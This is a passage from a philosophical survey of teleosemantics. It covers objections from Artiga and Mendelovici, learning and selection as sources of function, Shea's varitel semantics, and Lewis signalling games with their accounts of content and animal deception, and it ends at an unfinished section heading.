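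In *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, Artiga doubts that correlation can supply the missing explanation. True and false alarms carry the same correlational information, so that information cannot explain why the animal escaped on one occasion and wasted its energy on another. A signal may also carry information about something that would make the response fail. Female *Photinus* fireflies flash to attract males, and a predatory species imitates the flash to lure those males and eat them, so a flash raises the probability that a mate is present and also that a predator is.

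Artiga's other objection concerns new signals. Suppose a bee performs a dance that no bee has performed before, and there is no nectar where it points. This dance has never occurred with nectar at that place, so on Shea's definition it seems to have no content and cannot be false. As Artiga reports it, the definition applies to each type of signal. Shea could instead apply the condition to the whole code, since dances in general correlate with the locations the mapping rule assigns to them.

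Artiga also denies that the original theory is circular. An alarm's content depends on which conditions made fleeing succeed in the past, so calling today's alarm true does not imply that fleeing will succeed today. Similarly, elephants' tusks evolved because they were useful, but they now attract ivory hunters. Shea had anticipated this reply and thought it helped little, because the explanation still only places today's escape in a pattern of earlier ones.

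Even so, we learn from the explanation that there was a predator to escape from. If that is enough, Millikan is right that information is needed only to explain how a signalling system keeps going, and the input condition need not be part of the definition of content.

### Being wrong in the same way every time

Mendelovici's objection to theories like Millikan's grants that they can explain occasional mistakes, and concerns states that are never true. In its revised form, an organism's representation R *reliably misrepresents* a property P if:

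- R represents P.
- Whenever the organism uses R to attribute P to something, the attribution is false.
- These attributions reliably occur together with some type of condition.

An earlier version required only that "most or all" of the attributions be false. Artiga pointed out that the cockroach's alarm would then qualify, and teleosemantics can easily explain that case. Mendelovici accepted the correction, but added that false alarms probably have too many different causes to count as reliable.

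Mendelovici argues that experience could be reliable without being true, just as an exam could give a student similar results each time without measuring what it is supposed to measure. Her main example is colour. Even if nothing is really coloured, someone whose car always looks red to them can use that to find it in a car park. The experience is useful because it goes with a certain way of reflecting light, and it was presumably useful to their ancestors for the same reason. Because of that history, a teleosemantic theory counts the experience as true.

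Artiga replies that teleosemantics allows for some states that are always false. Suppose that a toad's prey signal means "fly" and that the toad spends its life in a laboratory where every small moving thing it sees is a nutritious pellet. Its signals will all be false, though they would be true if they meant "food". If flies died out, every toad's signals would be false. Mendelovici answers that such cases do not last. If toads go on living off pellets, selection will eventually favour responding to pellets, and the content will change. The theory cannot allow a "clean" case, in which the error is useful and stable over many generations.

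Artiga accepts this but sees no problem in it, because if a state represents whatever explains its selection, then of course it cannot represent anything else. Mendelovici replies that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly from a theory, and gives two reasons for rejecting this one.

One reason is that reliable misrepresentation might best explain some patterns in behaviour. People can recognise a dictionary in the dark by how heavy it feels, but may also wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. Both make sense if the experience tracks a relation between the dictionary and the earth but misrepresents heaviness as a property of the dictionary alone. A teleosemanticist could reply that the experience represents the relation correctly and that the mistake lies in the inference, so the example does not show that reliable misrepresentation occurs.

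The other reason is that teleosemantics makes it too easy to show that colours exist. I can tell by introspection that I have experiences of red, and I have good evidence that they are useful to me in the same way they were to my ancestors. If the theory is true, it follows that some things are or were red, even though I have not examined the surface of any object.

Artiga answers that scientists often infer past conditions in this way. Critics of the idea that humans evolved a fear of spiders point out that only about 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. Artiga takes these critics to assume that if we evolved to represent poisonous spiders, there must have been enough poisonous spiders. Mendelovici replies that the critics need only assume that the fear must have been useful, and a useful state need not be accurate.

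Artiga also argues that what colour experiences represent is a hard empirical question that introspection cannot settle, and that if science found they had never tracked anything, we should conclude that they represent nothing. Mendelovici objects that nobody could then think that there are no colours, because nobody would have a concept of colour. She also points out that critics of the crude causal theory relied on knowing, before they had a theory, that a thought about cats does not mean "cat or small fox". Teleosemanticists who use this kind of evidence against a rival theory can hardly dismiss it when it counts against their own.

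Mendelovici is right about this, and her point undermines Artiga's claim that her objection merely restates the theory. Teleosemanticists can still argue, case by case, that the independent evidence supports the contents they assign. For example, colour experience might represent a way of reflecting light without revealing that it is one. In her two papers, Mendelovici argues only that a theory of content should not rule out reliable misrepresentation in advance, without trying to prove that it actually occurs.

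## Learning and reinforcement as sources of function

People can represent traffic lights, although natural selection cannot have favoured any response to them in our distant ancestors. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, call this the problem of novel contents. Many teleosemanticists answer that learning is also a kind of selection and can give states new functions within a lifetime. To assess this answer, we need to know what makes a process count as selection.

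### What counts as selection

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that F is a function of S if S does F and S is there because it does F. This definition covers learning as well as evolution, but it also counts some effects that aren't functions. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) discusses a standard counterexample, a leaking hose whose gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to repair it. The hose keeps leaking because of what the gas does, but nobody thinks poisoning people is its function.

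The hose has no competing variants, whereas natural selection acts on variants with different consequences and retains some of them because of those consequences. The table shows how these requirements apply to other processes.

| Process | What varies | Does retention depend on consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits | Yes, through survival and reproduction |
| Trial-and-error learning | The movements an animal tries | Yes, through reward and punishment |
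| Neural selection | Connections between neurons | Only if what a connection does helps it survive |
| Classical conditioning | Associations between stimuli | No, it depends on what occurs together |
| Cultural transmission | Practices, words and techniques | Only if people keep or copy them because of what they do |

Edward Thorndike's experiments, which Blaisdell (2008) describes, are the classic case of trial-and-error learning. Thorndike shut a cat in a "puzzle box" with food in view outside. To get out, the cat had to press a lever, pull a string or push the door aside, depending on the box. He concluded that actions with desirable results become stronger in the situation where they occurred, while those with undesirable results become weaker.

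Neural selection is a less straightforward source of function. Edelman's *Neural Darwinism* (1993) reviews a theory from 1978 on which variation and selection among groups of neurons shape the brain. Neurons do compete for connections. At birth, several motor neurons connect to each of a rat's muscle fibres, and within weeks only one remains connected. But if that neuron kept its connection by luck, keeping it would not give the neuron a function.

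In cultural transmission, a child may copy a gesture just because other people make it. The child's own learning then gives the gesture no function, but Shea points out that the gesture may still have one if it spread through the group because it was useful.

### Dretske's account of recruitment

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske used trial-and-error learning to explain how a state's meaning could make a difference to what an animal does. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, sets out the account for a rat in a Skinner box, where pressing a bar delivers food only when a light is on:

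1. The rat's visual system already has a state, C, that indicates that the light is on. At this stage C has no connection with pressing the bar.
2. The rat sometimes presses the bar. If the light is on, it gets food.
3. These rewards forge a causal link, so that C now makes the rat press the bar.
4. The link forms because C indicates that the light is on, which is when pressing pays. A state that indicated the hum of a fan would have been no guide to when to press, so conditioning would not have given it this role.
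5. C thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on. It now represents that the light is on, and would do so falsely if something else triggered it.

Dretske called this process recruitment, and he distinguished two kinds of cause to show what it explains. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske 2004) illustrates them with a computer. Moving the mouse is the *triggering* cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming that make the cursor respond to the mouse are *structuring* causes. When the trained rat sees the light, C triggers a press. The structuring cause is the fact that C indicated the light during training, which is why C now causes pressing rather than something else. So what C indicates helps to explain the rat's behaviour, even though C's physical properties are enough to trigger the movement.

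According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske continued to hold that only learning produces content that can explain behaviour. If evolution had fixed the connection between a frog's signal and its snapping, the signal's content would not explain the snapping, because what the signal indicates in that particular frog would have played no part in forming the connection.

Stich doubts that the account gives C a definite content. When the experimenter closes one switch, it turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, that pressing the bar will bring food and that the city's power grid is working. Stich agrees that indicating the state of the power grid is not C's function, but sees no way to choose among the other candidates. The same problem arises outside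 the laboratory. A dog whose owner gets drunk and beats it may learn to hide when it hears someone fumbling with the lock. The state that makes it hide could represent the sound, the drunken owner or the coming beating.

The frog problem arises here too, and learning does not solve it. Neander's theory supports taking the light as the content, while Millikan's supports the availability of food, and both are compatible with Dretske's whole account of how the link formed.

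Stich's other objection is that it can be unclear what a state indicates. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and the harmless viceroy looks much the same. Where there are no viceroys, the bird's inner state indicates that a monarch is present, but where viceroys are common, it indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. If viceroys become steadily rarer across a region, there is no principled point at which the state starts to indicate monarchs alone, so in the middle it is unclear whether a bird that avoids a viceroy has made a mistake. Allowing indication to come in degrees would remove the need for a sharp boundary, but would bring back the problem of choosing among imperfect correlations.

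### Retention without reproduction

Justine Kingsbury objects that learning merely sorts things. A person who considers two hypotheses and rejects one keeps the other, but neither hypothesis has been copied. On the traditional account of selected functions, only things that belong to lineages of copies can acquire functions directly.

Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, replies that copying is an arbitrary requirement. On Garson's generalised theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it either to reproduce more than its rivals in a population or to outlast them. Garson argues that the traditional theory is attractive because it explains why a part is there and how the part can fail to do what it is for, and that a history of outlasting rivals explains both equally well.

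Garson and Papineau describe a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat tries both kinds of thing. Because only the red ones bring a reward, the connection from the "red" neuron survives and the other disappears. The surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding. On a consumer-based theory, its activity represents something edible, and on Neander's, it represents something red. Either way, the rat's ancestors need not have eaten anything like these objects.

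The main objection to Garson's account is that it makes functions too easy to acquire. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so hardness helps a rock to persist and would count as having a function. Yet nobody would say that a rock that erodes has malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion makes no difference to another's. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against each other. Garson replied that members of a population must interact with many others, not only their neighbours. Critics responded with the examples of a rockfall and a rock tumbler, in which every rock may hit every other.

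Peter Schulte proposed that members of a population must compete, each harming the others' prospects by improving its own. Rocks don't compete in this sense, because a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one. Garson thinks this proposal is close but too broad, because an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others without competing with them. Garson now defines a population as a group whose members affect one another's prospects by using common resources, which changes how easily the others can use them. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet this definition because they have no such resource.

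Synapses fit this definition fairly well. In zebrafish, for example, nerve fibres from the eye compete for sites in the tectum. It is harder to identify a resource that the movements of Thorndike's cat compete for. They might compete for time, since the cat cannot claw at the door and pull the string at once, but calling time a resource that movements "use" stretches the definition. Requiring copies would still exclude only some of the strange cases. Critics of the traditional theory have imagined clay crystals that undergo a form of natural selection, and a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones.

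### Derived functions and new concepts

Brandon Conley argues that we can explain learning without Garson's extension, because Millikan's theory already allows for derived functions. A chameleon's new colour pattern, for example, derives its function from the mechanism that produces it. Evolution may likewise have given a learning mechanism the function of fitting an animal to its surroundings, and the states that the mechanism produces would derive their functions from this one.

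Classical conditioning does not meet the test for selection. When a dog hears a bell before each meal, a link forms between the neurons that respond to the bell and those that respond to food, regardless of the consequences. Garson and Papineau nonetheless accept that this link has a derived function and represents that food follows the bell.

Shea thinks that some derived functions are much less specific than others. A mechanism for learning faces plausibly evolved to track individual people, so what an infant learns about a new babysitter's face has the function of tracking that babysitter. But classical conditioning is a very general mechanism. From how it evolved, we can infer only that a new association should track something useful that correlates with a pattern in the input. On Shea's view, the association's function remains highly indeterminate until the animal acts on it and feedback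 shapes the animal's behavior.

Concepts such as *quark* and *democracy* are harder still to explain by selection or reinforcement, because nobody's ancestors benefited from detecting quarks, and a physicist doesn't receive a reward each time a thought about one is true. In her 2017 book, Millikan proposes that people have mechanisms for recognising the same thing again, which she calls unitrackers, and that they keep or discard these depending on whether the resulting judgments contradict each other. In Garson and Papineau's example, someone's unitracker responds to both candyfloss and fibreglass insulation. After tasting both, the person judges that the stuff is sweet and that it is not sweet, so they must give up the unitracker or split it in two.

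This might work for quarks. Physicists identify them by several kinds of experiment, and if the results kept conflicting, they would revise or abandon the concept. But consistent results do not guarantee that there is anything to track. Scientists reasoned about caloric for decades before giving it up. *Democracy* fits less well, because people go on disagreeing about which countries are democracies without concluding that the concept is defective. Perhaps its content depends on other concepts, such as *vote* and *law*, or on how a community uses the word.

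Kim Sterelny and Neander therefore use selection only for basic representations and explain the rest by other principles. Garson and Papineau hope to avoid this division, but admit they have little systematic to say about concepts. The appeal to derived functions shows that a content can be new to evolution, but it does not yet identify which mechanism produces a concept like *democracy* or what that mechanism has the function of tracking.

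### Shea's varitel semantics

Shea's *varitel semantics* concerns relatively simple representations, such as those the brain uses to guide a reaching hand, and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. The theory combines functions with relations that a system can exploit.

The functions, which Shea calls task functions, have to meet two conditions:

- The outcome is *robust*. The system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
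- The outcome is *stabilised*. Producing it has contributed to evolutionary success, to learning or to an individual organism's survival.

Intentional design can replace stabilisation, but Shea does not use it to explain where content originally comes from. Shea adds the survival clause to standard teleosemantics. For example, a bacterium that changes direction when harmful chemicals increase may still be alive, and still behaving this way, partly because the same response saved it before.

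An exploitable relation connects the system's internal states to the world, and may be a correlation or a structural correspondence, like that between a map and a town. A state represents a condition when its relation to that condition helps explain how the system performs its task function.

Shea works through an imaginary device that moves along a line. A register *r* varies with its position, another register *t* stores a target, and the device calculates

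δ = t − r

and moves at a speed and in a direction that depend on δ. Suppose there is a charging point at position 10 and *t* is set to 10. At position 4, δ is 6 and the device moves forward. At position 13, δ is −3 and it moves back. It stops at 10, where δ is 0. Because it gets there from many starting points, and after someone pushes it off course, reaching 10 is a robust outcome.

To add learning, Shea supposes that *t* changes at random until the device happens to recharge, which fixes *t* at its current value. Reaching the charging point is then a task function. The device succeeds because *r* correlates with its position and δ with its distance from the charger, so *r* represents position and δ represents distance. If a fault makes *r* read 2 too high, the device stops at position 8, where *r* reads 10, and runs out of power because *r* misrepresents its position.

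A device that an earthquake assembled by chance would move in the same way. Shea argues that there would at first be no basis for calling one stopping place a success and another a failure, but that there would be once recharging had fixed the device's target. Similarly, Swampman would have no contents of this kind when he was created, but would soon begin to acquire them. This is easier to accept than the view that a creature without evolutionary history could never represent anything, however long it lived and learned.

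Some critics question whether the two halves of the theory belong together. The registers and their correlations explain how the device reaches the charger, while its history explains only why it is disposed to do so. Shea replies that robust outcomes, stabilising processes and suitable internal mechanisms tend to occur together in nature, and that this makes representation useful in explanations. But this tendency does not show that content requires all three.

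Other critics suspect that the theory depends on the interests of whoever is explaining the behaviour. Shea counts a rise in temperature and a rise in light as different inputs, but not 19.5°C and 20°C if a single detector treats them alike. This distinction isn't arbitrary, because it is based on how the mechanism works. It is less clear how many different inputs must lead to an outcome, or how much disturbance the outcome must withstand, for it to count as robust. Shea accepts that robustness comes in degrees and that content explains more when the outcome is more robust.

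### When reward and benefit come apart

If the experimenter in Stich's example disconnects the food dispenser but leaves the light working, the trained rat will see the light and press the bar without getting food. C is then true if it represents that the light is on, but false if it represents that pressing will bring food. The rat will eventually stop pressing, but that doesn't settle which content C had, since the missing food can explain the change on both theories.

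A different problem arises when a reward does the animal no good. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would vigorously stimulate their own brains with electricity. Later research traced the effect to midbrain neurons that release dopamine. Garson and Papineau report that, on a widely accepted hypothesis, dopamine signals that a reward was unexpected, and it may strengthen the synapses that helped produce the reward. Cocaine, nicotine and alcohol also release dopamine, whether or not anything biologically rewarding has happened.

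When a rat has learned to press a lever for stimulation, the content of the state that makes it press depends on where that state's function comes from. If the function comes from the rat's own learning, a successful press is one that delivers stimulation, so the state correctly represents that pressing will bring stimulation. If the function comes from the evolved learning mechanism, which is supposed to produce behaviour that leads to things like food, the state falsely represents that pressing will bring something beneficial.

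Garson and Papineau prefer the answer based on the rat's own learning. They describe the drug-driven process as a "rogue" selection mechanism, a by-product of the normal one, and think it natural to say that an addict's behaviour has the function of obtaining the drug. If they are right, derived functions cannot replace Garson's theory, because the two give different results in this case.

Harriet Fagerberg objects that such a theory produces conflicting functions. Garson accepts this but points out that the traditional theory does too, since selection may favour sexual aggression in individual water striders but disfavour it at the group level. This is a fair reply about functions, but content raises a further difficulty, because a state with two conflicting functions would seem to be true and false at the same time.

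One solution is to assign the contents to different states. The dopamine signal evolved to mark unexpected rewards, so it is false when a drug causes it. The state that prompts the lever press was shaped by what followed earlier presses, so it is true. Someone who relies on derived functions can still argue that both states are false, because evolution also built the mechanism that produced the second. Shea accepts that learning and evolution can conflict here, and treats the rat's behavior as a marginal case in which content explains less than it does when an animal works for food that also keeps it alive.

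## Signalling games as a model of meaning

Teleosemantic theories explain a signal's content by past cooperation between its producer and its consumer. They do not explain how that cooperation could begin before any signal meant anything. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game that researchers now use to study this question. Because the game has explicit payoffs and probabilities, researchers have also used it to define content precisely enough to calculate it.

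### States, signals and acts

Each round of a Lewis game has four steps:

1. Nature picks a state of the world at random.
2. The sender sees the state and sends a signal.
3. The receiver sees the signal, but not the state, and chooses an act.
4. Both players receive payoffs that depend on the state and the act.

The basic version has equal numbers of states, signals and acts. One act is right for each state, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise, whichever signal the sender uses. A sender's strategy assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's strategy assigns an act to each signal. A pair of strategies that always leads to the right act is a *signalling system*. A pair is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player would gain by changing only their own strategy.

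Lewis assumed that the players choose their strategies rationally and have common knowledge of the game. Bees and neurons do not, so the philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with selection or simple learning. To model selection, Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, uses the replicator dynamics, in which the share p(A) of a population that follows strategy A changes at the rate

dp(A)/dt = p(A) × [U(A) − Ū]

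Here U(A) is what followers of A earn on average, and Ū is the average over everyone. Strategies that do better than average spread.

In the urn model of learning, the sender has an urn for each state, containing balls labelled with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls labelled with acts. Each player draws a ball, follows the label and puts the ball back. If the act was right, each adds another ball with the same label, which makes the same choice more likely next time.

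### Two states

With two equally likely states, two of the sender's four strategies use a different signal for each state, and the other two always send the same signal. The receiver has two strategies that respond to the signal and two that ignore it. The average payoff is 0.5 if the sender ignores the state or the receiver ignores the signal. Otherwise, it is 1 if their codes match and 0 if their codes are opposite.

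There are therefore two signalling systems, which differ only in which signal goes with which state. The payoffs favour neither, which is why Lewis used the game to show how meaning could be conventional. But under selection, if slightly more senders use one code, receivers who follow that code do better and spread, which in turn gives those senders an advantage. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) shows that almost every starting population ends up at one of the two signalling systems.

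The game also has *pooling* equilibria, in which senders ignore the state and receivers ignore the signal. These are unstable when the states are equally likely, because a few mutants who share a code get the same average payoff with non-mutants as non-mutants get with each other, 0.5, but get 1 with other mutants.

Pooling becomes a real possibility when one state is much more likely than the other. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, supposes that state 1 occurs 90% of the time, so receivers who always choose act 1 are right 90% of the time without any information. Suppose also that half the senders always send signal 1 and the other half always send signal 2. A mutant receiver who follows the signals is right only half the time with these senders, and soon dies out. The population can therefore keep using signals that mean nothing.

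In *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) studied what happens when some offspring mutate. Skyrms reports that if senders and receivers mutate at the same low rate, pooling attracts populations only when the more likely state has a probability above about 0.78 or 0.79, and that if receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is never stable.

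Their model weights each state by its probability and by how much it matters. In the earlier example of an alarm, a predator was near on 1% of occasions, missing it lowered the payoff by 200, and fleeing needlessly lowered it by 1. The weights are 0.01 × 200 = 2 for danger and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for safety, so danger has about 67% of the total. This is below the threshold, so animals that could see predators reliably would almost always evolve an alarm for them, even though predators are rare. But if predators were near on only 0.1% of occasions, safety would have about 83% of the total weight, and some populations would evolve to pool.

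### How often signalling evolves

With three states, populations can also get stuck in *partial pooling*. The sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver responds to signal 1 sometimes with act 1 and sometimes with act 2. The sender and receiver succeed two-thirds of the time. Everyone would do better if senders used the spare signal to separate states 1 and 2, but in a suitably mixed population the first mutants that do this fare worse than the rest.

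The table combines simulations by Huttegger and colleagues with urn-learning results from Barrett's *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006). States are equally likely in every row except the last.

| Process | States | Runs that reach or approach a signalling system |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, very large population | 3 | about 95% |
| The same, with 0.1% or 1% mutation | 3 | all |
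| Selection, population of 1,000 | 3 | 86% |
| Selection, population of 100 | 3 | 41% |
| The same, with 5% mutation | 3 | 80% |
| Urn learning | 3 | 90% |
| Urn learning | 4 | 78% |
| Urn learning | 8 | 41% |
| Urn learning, probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 3 | none of 100 |

These figures depend heavily on the learning rule. When Barrett also removed a ball after each failure, success with four states rose from 78% to 99%. Shearer proves in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that another simple rule always reaches an optimal system, for any number of states and any probabilities.

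People show a similar pattern. *David Lewis in the Lab*, by Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, reports an experiment in which six senders and six receivers played in randomly changing pairs for 60 rounds at a time, using symbols with no agreed meaning. Groups quickly developed conventions when there were two equally likely states, but did so less often when one state was more likely than the other or when there were three states.

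In 1996 Skyrms claimed that the emergence of meaning was a "moral certainty", but he later retracted this. Even so, the models show that a useful correspondence between signals and states can arise among players who start with no shared meanings and do not understand the game. Selection and learning favour this correspondence only to the extent that it benefits the players, and they sometimes fail to reach the best one.

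### Informational content

Skyrms defines a signal's content by how much it changes the probability of each state. For a signal M and states S₁, S₂ and so on, the content is the list, or vector,

⟨ log₂ [P(S₁ | M) / P(S₁)], log₂ [P(S₂ | M) / P(S₂)], … ⟩

An entry is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, zero if it makes no difference and minus infinity if it rules the state out. Suppose there are four equally likely states and the sender uses M only in the second. M raises that state's probability from 1/4 to 1, so M's content is (−∞, 2, −∞, −∞). Isaac (2018) defends this kind of vector as a theory of natural meaning and traces the idea to Alan Turing's wartime work at Bletchley Park.

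In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) simplify the vector by listing only the probabilities of the states given the signal, here (0, 1, 0, 0). They add that a signal has no informational content if it changes none of the probabilities. When a signal rules some states out, one can state its content by joining the remaining states with "or".

Informational content does not depend on what the receiver does. Even if every receiver chose the worst possible act, the signals would have the same informational content as in a perfect signalling system. When this content is put into words, it also cannot be false. If a sender ever uses M in a state, M does not rule that state out, so whenever M is sent, the actual state is among those it leaves open. The crude causal theory had the same problem with Joan and the fox. For this reason, Birch argues in *Propositional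 content in signalling systems* that Skyrms's account cannot accommodate misrepresentation.

Another limitation concerns signals with parts. If senders combine a colour signal with a shape signal, the probabilities of the states given "red square" can be the same whether receivers understand "red" and "square" separately or have learned the combination as a unit. A signal is compositional if its parts contribute their own meanings to the whole. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, uses the standard measures of information to argue that syntax alone does not make signals compositional. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) reviews models that come closer to compositionality. In one, each signal carries a penalty, and the resulting pressure for efficiency can lead each basic signal to stand for just one aspect of the state.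 This matters for Millikan's claim that new signals can have content, because a receiver can understand a new combination only if it has learned something about the parts.

### Functional content and the bottleneck

Shea and colleagues keep informational content but add *functional content*, which measures how much each state helps to sustain the use of a signal. Signals have it only if some selection process keeps the system at an equilibrium and the receiver does not respond to every signal in the same way. The recipe for a signal M is:

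1. Find each player's baseline, which is their average payoff when the receiver adopts its best policy for ignoring signals.
2. For each state in which the sender uses M, find how far each player's payoff exceeds their baseline. If the players' gains differ, take the smaller. If either player fails to beat the baseline, enter 0.
3. Multiply each gain by the probability of that state given M.
4. Divide by the total, so that the entries sum to 1.

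In symbols, if gᵢ is the gain in state Sᵢ, the entry for that state is

gᵢ P(Sᵢ | M) / Σⱼ gⱼ P(Sⱼ | M)

One of their examples has three equally likely states but only two signals, which creates a bottleneck. Both players receive the same payoffs:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Without signals, the receiver does best by always choosing act 3, for a baseline average payoff of (2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4. With two signals, the best arrangement is that the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2 and signal 2 in state 3, and the receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1 and to signal 2 with act 3. The average payoff then rises to 7.

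Signal 1 leaves states 1 and 2 equally likely, so its informational content is (0.5, 0.5, 0), or "state 1 or state 2". Act 1 yields 7 in state 1, which is 3 more than the baseline, and 4 in state 2, which is the same as the baseline. Weighted by the probability of each state, the gains are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 0 × 0.5 = 0, so the functional content is (1, 0, 0), or just "state 1".

Signal 1 is therefore false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, even though the players want exactly the same thing and are using their two signals as well as they can. Shea and colleagues overlook this when they describe a later example as the first in which a signal has false content. A small change in the payoffs would also remove the result. If the payoff for act 1 in state 2 were 4.1 instead of 4, the functional content would be about (0.97, 0.03, 0). This vector is almost the same as before, but its verbal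 summary would now be "state 1 or state 2", and the signal would never be false. The vector is therefore a better guide to what sustains a signal than its verbal summary is, but we need something like the summary to call a signal true or false.

### A false mating signal

In Shea and colleagues' example, males signal their quality to females. If a female declines to mate, both animals get a payoff of 1. If she mates, the male gets 2 whatever his quality, while she gets 2 if his quality is high and 0 if it is low. Signalling reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 0.25 and a low-quality male's by 0.5. At one equilibrium, all high-quality males and a third of low-quality males signal, and females mate with half of the males that signal.

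At this equilibrium, half of signalling males are of high quality, which implies that a quarter of all males are. Among 24 males, for example, all 6 high-quality males signal, and so do 6 of the 18 low-quality males. The signal doubles the probability of high quality from 0.25 to 0.5, but does not rule out either quality. Its informational content is (0.5, 0.5).

The signal's functional content depends on the baseline, which is what each animal would get if the female ignored signals. Always mating would then give her an average of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so her best policy would be never to mate, which gives both animals 1. When a female accepts a high-quality male that has signalled, he gets 1.75 and she gets 2. When she accepts a low-quality male that has signalled, he gets 1.5 but she gets 0. Both do better than the baseline only when the male is of high quality, so the functional content is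 (1, 0). The signal therefore means that the male is of high quality, and it is false when a low-quality male sends it.

### What counts as deception

Shea and colleagues define deception as sending a false signal that leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If a low-quality male signals and the female rejects him, he has only attempted deception. On average, 3 of the 6 false signals among the 24 males succeed.

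Capuchin monkeys provide a real case. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) describes experiments in which researchers put pieces of banana on platforms as a group approached. Some subordinate monkeys gave alarm calls for ground predators when there were none, and nearby dominant monkeys fled about 40% of the time. On the definition above, the false calls that did not make them flee were at most attempts at deception.

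Skyrms had counted more cases as deceptive. In one game with three equally likely states, the sender uses signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2. The receiver responds with an all-purpose act that gives the sender a payoff of 10 and the receiver 8 in either state. If the receiver knew which of the two states it was in, it would choose a specialised act that gave it 10 but gave the sender only 2. The sender therefore does better by not revealing which of the two states it is.

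Skyrms called this deception, partly because the signal raises the probability of a state other than the actual one. In state 1, for example, it raises the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. Shea and colleagues reply that this also happens in the bottleneck, where the players have identical interests. They calculate that both players beat their baselines equally well in states 1 and 2, so the signal's functional content is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The signal means "state 1 or state 2", which is true whenever it is sent. In their view, the sender withholds information but does not deceive.

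In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez also argues that Skyrms's account of deception is too broad. Martínez treats the sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel, each trying to reduce a different kind of error, and finds fully cooperative cases that Skyrms's account classifies as deceptive.

Shea and colleagues' definition of deception may instead be too narrow, because it requires the sender to benefit. Withrington discusses a fungus that makes infected male cicadas flick their wings as females do, which attracts other males and spreads the infection. The signal is false and harms the receiver, but it benefits the fungus, not the cicada that sends it. To count this as deception, we would have to treat the fungus as the sender or drop the requirement.

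### Content from common interest

Skyrms later accepted that signals can have false content. Skyrms and Barrett propose determining a signal's content from the contexts in which sender and receiver have the same interests. A female *Photinus* firefly and her potential mate both benefit from an accurate flash, so the flash means that a receptive *Photinus* female is present. A predator that imitates this flash therefore sends a false signal, and would do so even if most flashes came from predators.

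This explains what is wrong with an argument about mimicry. Peter J. Lewis and a co-author point out in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) that a male that sees the flash learns something true, that it faces either a mate or a mimic. If that were the signal's content, the male would not be misled. Skyrms and Barrett can answer that the content comes only from the cases that involve mates. The functional content vector gives the same answer because its recipe uses the smaller of the two gains, and while the sender gains whether it is a mate or a predator, the male gains only when the sender is a mate.

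Birch proposes that a signal means what it would indicate at the nearest equilibrium where each state has its own signal. The three accounts can disagree about partial pooling. Suppose the sender nearly always uses signal 3 in state 3 and rarely uses signal 2, while the receiver nearly always responds to signal 1 with act 1.

| Account | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
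| Skyrms and Barrett | State 1 or 2 | State 3 | State 3 |
| Shea and colleagues | State 1 | State 3 | State 3 |

Birch's result for signal 2 is hard to accept, since the sender uses that signal only in state 3. But Birch's account has an advantage when no context gives the players common interests, because Skyrms and Barrett's proposal then assigns no content.

### Costs and conflicts that leave content undefined

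The recipe for functional content also yields no content in some games. The Sir Philip Sidney game, which biologists use to study costly signals, has equilibria at which signals match the states perfectly but both players do worse than they would without signalling. Since neither player does better than this baseline, the signals have no functional content. Shea and colleagues consider accepting this result, on the grounds that content requires *successful* coordination. They also suggest comparing payoffs with those from nearby ways of behaving, but do not work out how.

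Another problem arises when the players benefit in different states. Suppose both players would get 2 in every round without signals. With signals, the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and the receiver's response gives the sender 5 and the receiver 0 in state 1, and the reverse in state 2. Signal 2 works the same way for states 3 and 4. Each player averages 2.5, so signalling helps both of them. But in every state one player falls below the baseline of 2, so every entry is 0 and functional content is undefined.

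One could assign separate contents, so that signal 1 means "state 1" for the sender and "state 2" for the receiver. Or one could merge states 1 and 2 into a single state in which both players gain on average. Shea and colleagues could not find a rule that allows this merger without also turning every case of partial pooling into perfect signalling.

### States that the modeller chose

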